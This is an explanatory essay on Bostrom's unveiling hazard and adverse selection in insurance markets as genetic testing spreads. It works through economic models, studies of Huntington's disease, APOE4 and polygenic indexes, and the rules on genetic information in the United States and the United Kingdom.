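# Genetic testing, insurance and Bostrom's unveiling hazard

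## What Bostrom argued, and why insurance depends on ignorance

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks into about thirty types. Many of his examples involve an enemy, a rival or a weapon, but genetic testing in insurance involves none of these. Even if buyers and insurers all act honestly and legally, the market may break down, or stop doing what people valued it for, because someone has learned something true about a person's genes.

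Insurance works by risk pooling, in which many people pay a common premium and those who suffer no loss pay for those who do. A fair premium equals the buyer's expected loss, with no allowance for costs or profit, so someone with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has a fair premium of $1,000. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they will pay more than this to be rid of the risk, and the insurance business could not exist without them. Before offering cover, an insurer assesses the applicant's risk and sets a price, which is called underwriting. A predictive genetic test, which estimates the future risk of disease in someone without symptoms, could make that assessment much more accurate. It could also give the applicant knowledge that the insurer lacks.

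### The 2011 paper

Bostrom considers only true information, because the harm from falsehoods is mostly obvious. He catalogues ways information can do harm, but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He says that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to do both. His remarks on insurance are therefore claims about what can happen, not forecasts.

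Bostrom discusses insurance in the paper's fourth section, which covers damage to norms and markets that can leave some people worse off without benefiting anyone else. He begins with norms such as honesty, which benefits people in a society where most others are honest but leaves them open to exploitation where most are corrupt. True information about how others behave can therefore shift a society from mostly honest to mostly corrupt. He then turns to what he calls an information asymmetry hazard, the risk that a market fails because one party to a deal knows something the other does not.

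His first illustration is the used-car market, which became the standard example after the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the chance of getting a bad one, a "lemon". Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the cars still on offer are worse on average, and buyers lower their offers again.

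Genetic testing puts the buyer of insurance in the position of the car seller. Bostrom imagines a country with private health care where people can learn a great deal about their future health from genetic tests, but privacy law keeps the results from insurers. People who know they are at high risk buy more insurance, which is called adverse selection. Insurers expect this and raise premiums, which drives away people at low risk, and premiums rise again. In the extreme case the market collapses, though Bostrom concedes in a footnote that genes alone could hardly cause this, because so much of health depends on other things and on chance.

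Bostrom then supposes that the insurer sees the results too. Adverse selection disappears because neither side knows more than the other, but he argues that information shared by all parties can also destroy an insurance market. He calls this the unveiling hazard, the risk that markets or policies that depend on shared ignorance fail once everyone has the information. It is easy to confuse with adverse selection because the same test can cause either, but a law that prevents one may cause the other.

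### One market in three states of knowledge

A hypothetical market shows the difference. Three groups of equal size face a 2%, a 10% and a 30% chance of losing $100,000. Each person will pay up to 1.5 times their expected loss for full cover, and competition keeps premiums equal to the average expected loss of the people who buy.

If nobody knows who belongs to which group, everyone faces the average risk of 14%. The premium is $14,000 and each person would pay up to $21,000, so everyone buys.

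Now suppose buyers learn their group but insurers do not. People in the 2% group will pay at most $3,000, so they leave. The average expected loss among those who remain is $20,000, and insurers must charge that much to break even. People in the 10% group will pay at most $15,000, so they leave too. Only the 30% group is left, paying $30,000. Two thirds of the population now go without cover, although all of them would have paid more than it costs to insure them.

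If insurers know the groups as well, they can quote each group its own price, and everyone buys.

| Chance of losing $100,000 | Most they will pay once they know | Premium if nobody knows | Premium if only buyers know | Premium if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,000 | $14,000 | no cover | $2,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $14,000 | no cover | $10,000 |
| 30% | $45,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

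The information asymmetry hazard is the loss of cover in the column where only buyers know their risk. The unveiling hazard appears in the last column, where everyone has full cover but the cross-subsidy is gone. The 30% group pays $16,000 more than it did when nobody knew the risks, while the 2% group saves $12,000 and the 10% group saves $4,000.

In this example, keeping results from insurers does not help the 30% group, whose members pay $30,000 either way. But if people had been willing to pay twice their expected loss, the 10% group would have stayed insured at $20,000, and the 30% group would have kept part of its subsidy.

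The example also assumes that insurers sell only full cover. In *Medical Testing and Insurance Markets*, the economist Ray Rees (2004) explains that if insurers can limit cover, they may offer a cheap policy with low cover, which people at high risk avoid because they are too likely to need more. In his illustration, a low-risk person with a 1% chance of losing €100,000 gets only €20,000 of cover, for a fair premium of €200. Low-risk buyers stay in the market, but with much less protection than they want.

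The situation in which only buyers know their risk is also unstable if the law lets people volunteer their results. Members of the 2% group can show theirs and pay $2,000. The 10% group then has good reason to do the same, and insurers can assume that anyone who shows nothing is a bad risk. Rees applies this to people who have not yet been tested. If insurers cannot tell who has been tested, a person can show a good result and withhold a bad one, so taking the test seems to have no downside. Everyone who does not already know they are at high risk therefore takes it. Disclosure ends the adverse selection, so everyone gets full cover, but it also ends the pooling, because each risk group pays its own price.

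The assumption that everyone buys at separate prices is optimistic, because many households could not afford a $30,000 premium, however much they wanted the cover. *Genetic Testing and Genetic Discrimination* (2021) models this problem and finds that after a positive test some people may turn down even a fair premium because it is too expensive. Keeping everyone in the market then requires a cross-subsidy.

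### Whether prediction by itself does harm

Bostrom argues that if insurance served only to reduce uncertainty, better prediction would make it both unnecessary and impossible, and "no harm would be done". In his account, the harm arises because insurance also redistributes from the fortunate to the unfortunate. Selfish people take part in insurance, he says, because they do not know beforehand which they will be.

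Forty years earlier, the economist Jack Hirshleifer had given a reason to doubt the first half of this in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He studied people who own claims to a single good, corn, in two possible futures, one with more corn than the other. If they all own the same claims, a public announcement of which future is coming shifts prices but changes nothing else, since there is no more corn than before. If they own different claims, they want to trade so that each has something to eat either way. An announcement made before they have traded fixes who is rich and who is poor. Hirshleifer called this a distributive risk, and concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to say nothing before they had traded.

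He wrote about corn, but his argument also applies to insurance. Before anyone takes the test, a person in the three-group market can buy cover for a fixed $14,000. If results are about to become public, she faces equal chances of a premium of $2,000, $10,000 or $30,000. The average is still $14,000, but a risk-averse person would rather pay that amount for certain. She faces what economists call premium risk, the risk that new information about a person will raise the price of their insurance.

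An example from Rees allows a rough estimate of the loss. One person in ten has a 50% chance of losing €100,000 and the rest have a 1% chance, so the pooled premium is €5,900. After a test, the premium is €50,000 for those at high risk and €1,000 for everyone else. For someone with an income of €60,000 and the logarithmic utility function in Rees's appendix, the gamble over which premium they will face is about as bad as paying the pooled premium and losing another €4,700 for certain.

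So Bostrom's claim is true only of a person who already knows her group. If she doesn't know it, insurance could have covered that uncertainty too. Bostrom is right that shared information can do harm, but he counts the harm as a loss to redistributive justice, whereas Hirshleifer identifies a loss that a wholly selfish person would count as her own.

This loss does not show up in the invented market because the rule for what people will pay leaves out uncertainty about premiums. The average buyer pays $7,000 less than the most she would have paid, whether nobody knows their risk or everyone does.

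Hirshleifer added that people have no such reason to fear news that comes after they have traded, and that news may be worth its cost if it lets them produce more. The second point matters a great deal in medicine, because a warning can lead to treatment. In Rees's example, a €10,000 preventive treatment that cuts the high risk from 50% to 25% is just enough to make the test worth having.

Life insurance is another exception. Michael Hoy and Mattias Polborn point out that insurers cannot limit how much cover a person buys, because she can take out policies with several companies, and that the right amount depends on her risk. Their 1998 paper, *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*, describes people who find life insurance too expensive when they don't know their risk. After testing, those who get bad news can buy it and the others continue without it, and none of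 them is worse off in expectation. If the new buyers are less risky than the existing ones, the price falls. In the more usual kind of insurance, where the size of the loss is fixed, Hoy and Polborn agree that results shared with insurers leave risk-averse people worse off, as judged before testing, and that results known only to buyers leave them worse off still. Each person nevertheless gains by taking the test, because her own decision does not change the price, but everyone taking it causes the harm.

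### Insurance bought before the test

The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1994) proposed in *Genetic Testing* that people insure against bad news before it arrives. They would buy "genetic insurance" before taking a test, and if the result was bad, it would pay enough to cover the higher premiums that follow.

In the three-group market, such a policy would pay nothing to someone found to be in the 2% group, $8,000 to someone in the 10% group and $28,000 to someone in the 30% group. Its fair premium would be the average payment, $12,000. Each person would then buy ordinary cover at their group's price. Someone in the 2% group would pay $12,000 plus $2,000, while someone in the 30% group would pay $12,000 plus $30,000 and receive $28,000. Everyone would pay a net $14,000, the same as when nobody knew their group, and would also have a test result they could act on.

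In a later blog post, *Genetic Insurance*, Tabarrok notes two extensions. The economist John Cochrane generalised the idea to any new information that changes the cost of a person's health insurance, which would protect people in the long term without tying them to one insurer. Helene Schernberg showed that even people with full, secure health cover might want genetic insurance, because after bad news they may wish to spend more of their money while they are still well.

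Most people know something about their genetic risk before the test, because they know what their parents died of. This is Rees's main objection. If buyers know their family history and insurers do not, adverse selection moves from ordinary insurance to genetic insurance. If insurers know it too, they will charge for it. Suppose family history already identifies everyone in the 30% group. They would pay $28,000 for a policy that returns $28,000, so their cover would still cost them $30,000. The other two groups could still pool with each other, at $6,000 per person. Tabarrok wanted the law to forbid testing without genetic insurance, so that people could not wait to buy it until they expected bad news. Rees finds this compulsion awkward in a scheme meant to rest on voluntary contracts, and it would not change what people already know from their family history.

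The economist David Friedman, in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, comes to a similar view by comparing four legal rules for a test that detects bad hearts. He thinks the best rule lets insurers ask whether a customer has had the test. People can then buy insurance first, at the price for a random customer, and take the test afterwards. He doubts the rule would work in practice, since anyone could take the test secretly in another country.

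Rees prefers a tax. Insurers charge each group its fair premium. The state takes $12,000 from each policy sold to the 2% group and $4,000 from each sold to the 10% group, and pays $16,000 towards each policy in the 30% group. Everybody again pays $14,000, and nobody ever has to be ignorant of their risk. A commenter on Friedman's essay suggests the same thing and adds that people could then set the subsidy at whatever size they think right, since there is no reason to suppose that the amount that resulted from ignorance was the best one. This is a good answer to the economic problem, but it leaves open whether voters who know their own group would support the tax.

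### Rawls, the safety net and repeated games

Bostrom discusses that political question using the philosopher John Rawls's idea that just rules for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Tabarrok, in *Notes on Genetic Insurance*, finds "Rawlsian undertones" in his own proposal because people really are ignorant of some of their genes before the test.

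Bostrom is concerned with the ordinary ignorance that gives selfish people a reason to support rules they might have chosen behind Rawls's hypothetical veil. This ignorance comes in degrees. Rich people may back a social safety net partly because they, their children or their grandchildren could need it oneday, and their support might weaken if they knew for certain that none of them would. Support for free speech and minority rights could weaken in the same way among people who were sure they would never be censored or persecuted. Bostrom credits a similar point to a 1990 paper by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who also argued that bitter conflict would follow if people could know in advance that a policy was going to harm them, perhaps beyond compensation.

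In the insurance market, two of the three groups pay less once everyone knows their risk, so selfish voters would end the common premium by two to one. In Rees's example the majority is nine to one, and he expects that in a country with public health insurance some politician would seek those votes, perhaps by promising privatisation. Voters are not so selfish in every country or on every question, and Bostrom writes only that support "might" weaken.

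Whether losing the insurance pool would be unjust is a separate question, because philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* starts from the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil and derives a rule that moves resources away from disabled people. Someone who wants to defend the pool may do better to argue for it directly than to rely on the ignorance that happened to support it.

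Bostrom's last extension concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If they play repeatedly without knowing how many rounds there will be, each has a reason to cooperate so that the other will keep cooperating. That reason disappears if both know there will be exactly ten rounds. Both betray in the tenth because there is no future cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, cooperating in the ninth gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Shared, accurate knowledge of how long the relationship will last is enough to ruin it, at least between players who expect each other to reason this way, even though they have learned nothing about themselves.

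### Responses

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. The benefits of knowledge may outweigh its harms by so much that people still gather too little of it, and ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers. He is also wary of secrecy, because policies to restrict information have often served special interests. People can insure against some risks or hedge them with financial instruments, and Tabarrok's policy would fit in this category.

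Bostrom suggests providing more information when the danger comes from having only part of it, as in some information asymmetries. In the insurance case, giving insurers the test results restores cover for the 2% and the 10% groups, but it also makes permanent the separate prices described in the unveiling hazard.

He also mentions publicly funded universal health care, which would remove the problem of asymmetric health information. Everyone would be in the scheme and nobody's contribution would depend on a test result, so what anyone knows about the risks would not affect the pool. The 2% group could not leave by declining to buy, though its members could still vote for a party that promises to let them opt out.

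## Do people who learn their genetic risk unbalance the pool?

The invented market collapsed because people at high risk kept buying while people at low risk left. Whether real buyers behave like this depends on how much they learn from a test, how many of them take it, and whether they act on the result. Huntington's disease offers the clearest evidence because the test predicts it with near certainty, but the disease affects only about one person in 10,000. About 15% of people carry APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A polygenic index, which sums the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a disease or trait, can give everyone a score.

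### Huntington's disease

A single mutation causes Huntington's disease, which gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 a test has been able to show who has it. Between 70% and 80% of patients eventually enter a nursing home and stay for an average of about six years.

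Long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home, is therefore a bargain for anyone likely to develop the disease. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) calculated in *Genetic Adverse Selection* that for each dollar of premium, a typical American policy returned 82 cents on average, but $2.40 for a 40-year-old with a 50% chance of having the mutation and almost $4 for a known carrier. The application forms they read had no questions about genetic risk or family history, so a healthy carrier would probably pay the same price as anyone else.

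The sample came from a study of about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease, usually a parent, and had not taken the test when they joined. The comparison group was people aged 65 and under in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey. About 10% of the comparison group owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of untested people at risk and 49% of those who had since learned that they carried the mutation. The comparison group was much older, averaging 58 years against 41, and older people are more likely to own this insurance, so the true gap may be wider.

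People who choose to take a test may be more cautious than those who don't, and cautious people buy more insurance. The best comparison is therefore between carriers and non-carriers who took the test, since chance decided which of them inherited the mutation. Of those who learned they did not have it, 19% owned long-term care insurance. The comparison uses only 71 observations of carriers and 32 of non-carriers, including repeat interviews with the same people. The researchers had to infer the test results from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. After they adjusted for age, income and other differences, a gap as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

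Half of the known carriers had no policy, which is odd given how much a policy was worth to them. Oster and colleagues suggest that some expected Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes, to pay for their care, and that others wrongly believed insurers would turn them down.

Huntington's disease is too rare to unbalance the pool by itself. Oster and colleagues modelled a single insurer selling one policy to two kinds of people, most of them at ordinary risk and a few almost certain to need care. The insurer can profitably sell to both at one price until the high-risk group reaches about 2.5% of the population. Above that, it makes more money by raising the price sharply and selling only to the high-risk group. Under a different assumption about when ordinary-risk buyers stop buying, the threshold is 5%. If everyone eligible in 2009 had taken the available tests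 for Huntington's and three other diseases that worried insurers, only about 0.1% of the population would have been in the high-risk group.

Below the threshold, ordinary buyers keep subsidizing carriers as long as insurers can't see the test results. Above it, ordinary buyers have no cover and carriers already pay their full cost, so showing insurers the results would help ordinary buyers without hurting carriers. The invented market had the same two outcomes, depending on how much people were willing to pay above their expected loss.

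### APOE4 and Alzheimer's disease

Everyone has two copies of the APOE gene. One copy of the APOE4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease two- or threefold, and two copies raise it about fifteenfold or more, at least in white populations. Many carriers never develop the disease, so a positive result is a much weaker reason to buy insurance than a positive result for Huntington's.

The evidence on what insurance they buy comes from two trials in the REVEAL series, which tested relatives of people with Alzheimer's. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) covers 148 people from the first trial, all of whom had a parent with the disease. Forty-eight learned that they carried APOE4, and 54 learned that they did not. The other 46 received only a risk estimate based on sex and family history.

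Over the next year, eight carriers (17%) changed their long-term care insurance, compared with one non-carrier (2%) and two people who did not learn their result (4%). After adjusting for other differences, Zick and colleagues estimated that the odds of a change were 5.76 times as high for carriers as for people who had not learned their result. When they checked this by repeatedly resampling the data, the estimate fell to 1.75, with a range that included no effect, and they called the finding "only suggestive".

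Many more people thought about changing their cover than did so. The systematic review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* reports that, in the same trial, 46% of carriers, 22% of non-carriers and 33% of those who had not learned their result were considering a change. Very few people in the last group made one. After Zick and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the link between test results and these intentions disappeared.

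This matters for interpreting the second trial, which had 276 participants. Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance*, analysed 253 of them and found that 24% of carriers had changed their long-term care insurance or planned to, compared with 9% of people with two copies of the most common variant. Carriers' odds were 2.31 times as high. This result is statistically firmer than the first trial's, but it combines purchases with plans. According to the systematic review, only carriers who had approached the study themselves reported plans. Taylor and colleagues note that people who have watched a relative live with Alzheimer's may be more likely to act than the general public.

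They also examined whether APOE4 predicts use of the care that the insurance covers. Among about 2,000 older people in North Carolina, carriers had a 12.7% probability of entering a nursing home during the study, compared with 10.1% for people with two copies of the common variant. APOE4 carriers make up far more than 2.5% of the population, but that threshold from the Huntington's model does not apply to them because the model assumes carriers are nearly certain to claim.

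For both diseases, the evidence that high-risk people join the pool is stronger than the evidence that low-risk people leave it. Zick and colleagues found that no non-carriers cut their cover during the year. In the Huntington's sample, people who learned that they didn't have the mutation owned slightly less insurance than untested people, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Extra high-risk buyers alone can make a pool lose money, but a spiral also requires low-risk buyers to leave.

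The type of insurance matters too. The first REVEAL trial found no significant changes in health, life or disability insurance. Zick and colleagues think this is unsurprising because the disease tends to begin in old age, after people have stopped working, raised their children and paid off their mortgages.

### Doubts about death spirals

The legal scholar Peter Siegelman thought courts and policymakers worried far too much about adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004), he accepts that it sometimes happens, but argues that complete collapse, often called a "death spiral", is much rarer than people suppose.

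One of his reasons is that buyers must predict their own risk better than the insurer does, and people are poor at this kind of prediction. He cites a survey of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts did clearly better in only 6% of the studies, even though they usually had more information. This objection is weaker for genetic testing than for, say, a driver's private knowledge of her own habits, because a testing company can calculate the risk and give the buyer a number.

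Siegelman's other evidence is harder to dismiss. A study of life insurance found that people are slow to change their cover when prices or their own risks change. Another study, of long-term care insurance, found that people knew things about their risk that insurers did not, and that those at higher risk bought more cover. But cautious people also bought more and were less likely to need care, so the two effects cancelled out. New York required health insurers to charge everyone in a community the same premium, which gave young and healthy people a reason to leave. Economists nevertheless found no death spiral.

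This evidence concerns what people knew about themselves before genetic tests were cheap. Oster and colleagues agree that differences in caution have so far offset adverse selection in long-term care insurance. But they expect genetic knowledge to grow, and see little reason for the differences in caution to grow too. The Huntington's results show that some people act on genetic information when it is strong enough.

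More recent evidence from Britain doesn't settle the matter. The Association of British Insurers commissioned a review from the Cambridge Centre for Health Services Research. In *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*, Rodriguez-Rincon, Parkinson and colleagues (2022) found only limited research on what people do about insurance after a genetic test. They saw some potential for adverse selection but could not tell how much there was. The experts they interviewed did not think insurance was a main concern for people taking tests in Britain, where health care is universal. The association replied that a lack of evidence for adverse selection does not prove there is none, according to *'Limited evidence' that consumer genetic testing triggers insurance buying* (Simons, 2022). That is true, but the association has an interest in the answer.

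### Polygenic indexes and critical illness insurance

Actuaries have also estimated the effect of genetic testing, using life tables and simulated customers. They mostly studied single mutations or a handful of variants, and often concluded that tests would cause little adverse selection. However, a 2016 report for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, which looked at known mutations for six conditions, predicted high levels of it. In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) accept that single mutations are unlikely to do much harm to the market, because they are rare and often show up in a family's medical history, which insurers can ask about.

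Unlike these tests, polygenic indexes combine a million or more variants and sort the whole population, including people whose relatives have all been healthy. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Azevedo and colleagues estimate what would happen if buyers knew their indexes and insurers could not use them. They study critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a listed disease is diagnosed. It suits the question because the insured event is the disease itself, and geneticists have already measured how well genes predict many of the diseases it covers.

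Their data come from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information on about 500,000 people, linked to National Health Service records. They model a policy bought at 35 that pays out if a covered disease appears by 65. Some versions cover one disease and others cover six, from a list that includes common cancers, coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes.

Insurers in the model first use everything except genetic data, such as age, weight, smoking and family history. They charge one price to everyone whose predicted risk is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average. Azevedo and colleagues then ask how much the true risks vary within that group under four scenarios:

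- Buyers know only the non-genetic factors.
- Buyers also know their current polygenic index.
- Buyers know a future index that captures as much of the variation in disease risk as today's measured genetic variants are thought to account for. This is the lower estimate.
- Buyers know a future index that captures all the genetic variation implied by comparisons of identical and fraternal twins. This is the upper estimate.

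The average risk of prostate cancer in this group is about 5%. With the lower future estimate, a man near the bottom of the range would know his risk was 0.4% and a man near the top would know his was 16.5%, but the insurer would charge them the same.

To turn this spread into a measure of adverse selection, they use the implicit tax, which the economist Nathaniel Hendren introduced in 2013. It is the extra price, relative to their own fair premium, that buyers would pay if pooled with everyone at equal or higher risk. If *r* is a buyer's risk and *P* is the average risk of everyone at *r* or above, then:

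implicit tax = [*P* / (1 − *P*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *r*)] − 1

The fractions come from a contract in which the insurer pays $1 if the loss happens and the buyer pays the premium only if it doesn't. Someone with a 10% risk has a fair premium of 0.1/0.9, or about 11.1 cents. If she shares a pool with an equal number of people at 30%, the average risk is 20% and the premium is 0.2/0.8, or 25 cents. That is 2.25 times her fair premium, so her implicit tax is 125%. The 10% group in the invented market shared the same mix of risks after the 2% group left, but its premium was only twice its fair premium because everyone in that market paid in advance, including those who later had a loss.

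For each policy, Azevedo and colleagues report the lowest implicit tax that anyone up to the 80th percentile of risk would face. If people won't pay even that, the market cannot survive by selling to the riskiest fifth and then attracting others. Hendren found values of 7–35% in markets that worked and 43–83% in markets that had failed, meaning insurers would not serve them.

| Policy | Non-genetic factors only | Current index | Future index, lower estimate | Future index, upper estimate |
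|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6.3% | 26.5% | 61.5% | 410.1% |
| Breast cancer (women) | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Prostate cancer (men) | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Six diseases, men | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
| Six diseases, women | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |

The policies covering six diseases stay within the range of working markets with current indexes, but with future indexes every policy in the table falls within or above the range of failed markets, although the women's policy barely reaches it on the lower estimate. The figures for Alzheimer's disease are far higher, above 1,000% with either future index, but they are less informative than they seem. So few people develop the disease before 65 that most buyers' fair premiums are close to zero, and almost any price common to all buyers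 is a huge multiple of them.

The implicit tax measures only how much risks differ, so Azevedo and colleagues built a second model to estimate how many people would buy insurance. It uses the Health and Retirement Study, which includes survey answers about how much risk people will tolerate. They set the model up so that 30% of people bought a heart disease policy when nobody had genetic information. The share fell to 21.4% when buyers knew their current index, and to zero with either future index.

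The fall to 21.4% with the current index meant that more than a quarter of the buyers had left, even though the implicit tax on this policy was only 18.9%, well within Hendren's range for working markets. A market can therefore pass his test while many people go without cover they would otherwise have bought.

### How many people test, and what they do next

These results assume that everyone knows their index. If only 10% of people do, adverse selection stays low however accurate the index becomes. If 50% do, adverse selection still threatens the single-disease policies with future indexes. The six-disease policies fall just below Hendren's failed range on the lower estimate and inside it on the upper one. Azevedo and colleagues expect testing to become common because health services are already running trials and companies sell disease scores for less than $150. They do not predict when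 indexes will reach the accuracy they assume.

The models also assume that buyers combine genetic and other information correctly. In the second model, people then buy whenever the policy is worth its price to them. The earlier studies give reason to doubt this. Half of the known Huntington's carriers went without a policy that would have returned almost four times its cost, and about five in six APOE4 carriers made no change to their insurance in the first year after testing. If people with good polygenic scores are as slow to drop their insurance as people with bad ones are to buy it, the real market will shrink less than the model predicts. It might also shrink slowly, since people who do nothing in the first year can still change their insurance later.

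Azevedo and colleagues restricted their UK Biobank analysis to people of European ancestry, because good genetic indexes are not yet readily available for others. In a mixed population, many buyers would for now learn less from an index than the results suggest, so adverse selection would be weaker. It would also be weaker if insurers could predict risk better from non-genetic data, because they would then see more of the risk that the index reveals.

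### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom concedes in footnote 20 that complete collapse is unrealistic, because so much of health is not genetic. There is some support for this in health insurance, which was his example. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study of 56,396 pairs of twins covered by a large American insurer. The study attributed about 29% of the variation in claim costs to genetic differences, and current indexes predict much less of it than that. Many people in the United States also get health insurance through an employer that does not assess their individual risk, so they have less opportunity to choose a policy based on a test.

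But his reason is too weak to support the general conclusion. The lower future estimate for colorectal cancer assumes an index that explains only 9% of the variation in risk, yet the implicit tax is still 61.5%, well within the range for markets that had failed. An insurer can cope with a great deal of uncertainty about who will fall ill, as long as its customers share that uncertainty. It gets into trouble when people paying the same price can tell that their risks are very different, and a modest genetic contribution can be enough for that.

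The 9% and the 29% are not directly comparable, because one describes the chance of getting a disease and the other the size of medical bills. Nobody has yet calculated the implicit tax for health insurance in the same way. The six-disease policies suggest that broad cover is safer. On the lower future estimate, each has a smaller implicit tax than a policy for any one of its diseases, because a person with a bad score for one disease may have a good score for another. Health insurance covers far more than six conditions. Bostrom is probably right about the market he described, but a policy that pays out for one heritable disease could fail if most buyers knew their scores and acted on them.

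## Who may see the results: the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

Those estimates assume that insurers cannot use the scores, and whether they can depends on the country and the type of policy. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia all prevent predictive test results from affecting the price of health care. They differ over life insurance and similar policies, which replace income or pay a lump sum after death or illness.

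### The United States

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which Congress passed in 2008, bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, and employers from using it in decisions about staff. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it protects only people who are still healthy. In 2009 a health insurer could not charge a woman more for a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, but in most states it could turn her away once she had the disease.

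With GINA, the United States on paper met the conditions Bostrom imagined, with private health insurance, genetic tests and a privacy law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is much of the reason the market did not unravel as his scenario suggests. Since 2014, insurers selling to individuals and small employers have had to accept every applicant and can vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use.

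By itself, that rule would make adverse selection worse. People who are already ill know far more about their future medical bills than a genetic test could tell them, and insurers must ignore that too. Subsidies help keep healthy people in the market. They limit what eligible buyers pay for a standard plan to a share of their income, so the government absorbs most of any rise in the premium. In the invented market, if only buyers know their group, a subsidy of $11,000 each would cut the price of the pooled policy from $14,000 to $3,000, which is just what the 2% group will pay. Everyone stays, and taxpayers bear most of the cost. Most people can also sign up only during a fixed period each year, so they cannot wait for a diagnosis. The Act originally fined people who went without cover. Congress cut the fine to zero from 2019 and the market survived, which suggests that the subsidies did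 more than the fine to keep healthy people insured.

Life insurance has no such support, and people involved in the debate disagree about why GINA left it out. They argued about it in February 2026 at a meeting of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), whose members write model laws for states to adopt. In the minutes, *Life Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026), Jill Rickard of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) explains that a life insurer cannot change the price of a policy that may run for 50 years, whereas a health insurer sets new prices annually. Lisa Schlager of FORCE, a charity for people with hereditary cancer risks, gives a political reason that is compatible with Rickard's. She says patient groups wanted life insurance included, but the law could pass only without it because the industry was opposed.

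States can fill the gap, but most still allow life insurers to use results they find in an applicant's medical records. The law professor Anya Prince (2025) pointed out in a letter to NCOIL that an applicant may refuse access to the records, but the company can then refuse to consider the application. She counted at least nine states that require an actuarial justification for using genetic information, meaning evidence that it helps predict claims. Florida went further in 2020. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*, life insurers there may not ask for genetic information, and a result the applicant volunteers cannot change the premium.

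NCOIL's draft model law was much weaker. Its central clause would stop life insurers cancelling cover solely because of genetic information, but the insurers told the meeting that they never reassess existing policyholders. Prince objected that the clause would write existing practice into law. ACLI (2026) backed the draft in April 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026), the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3989* (2026) and the Rhode Island legislature's *H 7861* (2026) proposed stronger rules. *State lawmakers push bill to stop insurance termination based on genetic tests* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar bill in New York.

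Both sides cite Florida. Rickard told NCOIL that it was too early to judge whether the ban would affect premiums there, because life insurers may not pay claims for decades. Schlager answered that Florida's premiums had risen more slowly than the average of 6% to 8%, and that nobody had seen a rush to buy. Rickard is right that claims may take decades, but insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect, so slow growth is some evidence that they do not yet expect many more.

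### The United Kingdom

British insurers restricted their use of genetic test results by agreement with the government, without an Act of Parliament. In 2000 a government committee approved the use of Huntington's test results in life insurance. The following year, after criticism from MPs and the government's genetics advisers, insurers accepted a five-year moratorium on most uses of predictive tests. They and the government extended it several times, then replaced it in October 2018 with a Code that has no expiry date. The Association of British Insurers requires its members to follow the Code, and most other insurers have signed up.

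Under the Code, insurers may never press anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the results of diagnostic tests, which doctors use to explain symptoms that a patient already has. They may request a predictive result only for Huntington's disease, and only when the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. The Code also sets limits for critical illness insurance (£300,000) and income protection (£30,000 a year), but these currently have no effect because the government has approved no test for either.

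The UK government published its latest three-year review, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, in March 2026. Insurers may apply to add other conditions to the list, but none has done so in over 20 years. The industry was "largely content" and thought it was sufficiently protected against applicants who know more than insurers do. Of the life policies that began in 2024, 93% were below the £500,000 limit. Insurers recorded five complaints that year about their use of genetic results.

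The lack of applications is better evidence that adverse selection is low than the industry's statements that it is content. Insurers had a formal way to get more information and did not think it worth using. But they may also have feared that applying would look bad and provoke a stricter law, so the lack of applications does not prove that adverse selection is negligible.

Insurers' access to genetic test results matters less in the United Kingdom because the National Health Service already pools the cost of care through taxation, the remedy Bostrom mentioned. Someone who cannot get critical illness insurance loses a lump sum but still receives treatment.

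Testing is spreading, however. Our Future Health, a research programme, aims to recruit up to five million adults and offer them disease-risk scores. Participants need not tell insurers their scores, because the Code exempts results obtained only through research. Five million is a little under a tenth of British adults, and Azevedo and colleagues found that adverse selection stayed low at close to that level of testing. The health service plans to try out similar scores in ordinary care, where the research exemption would not apply and patients would have to rely on the Code's ban on insurers asking for predictive results.

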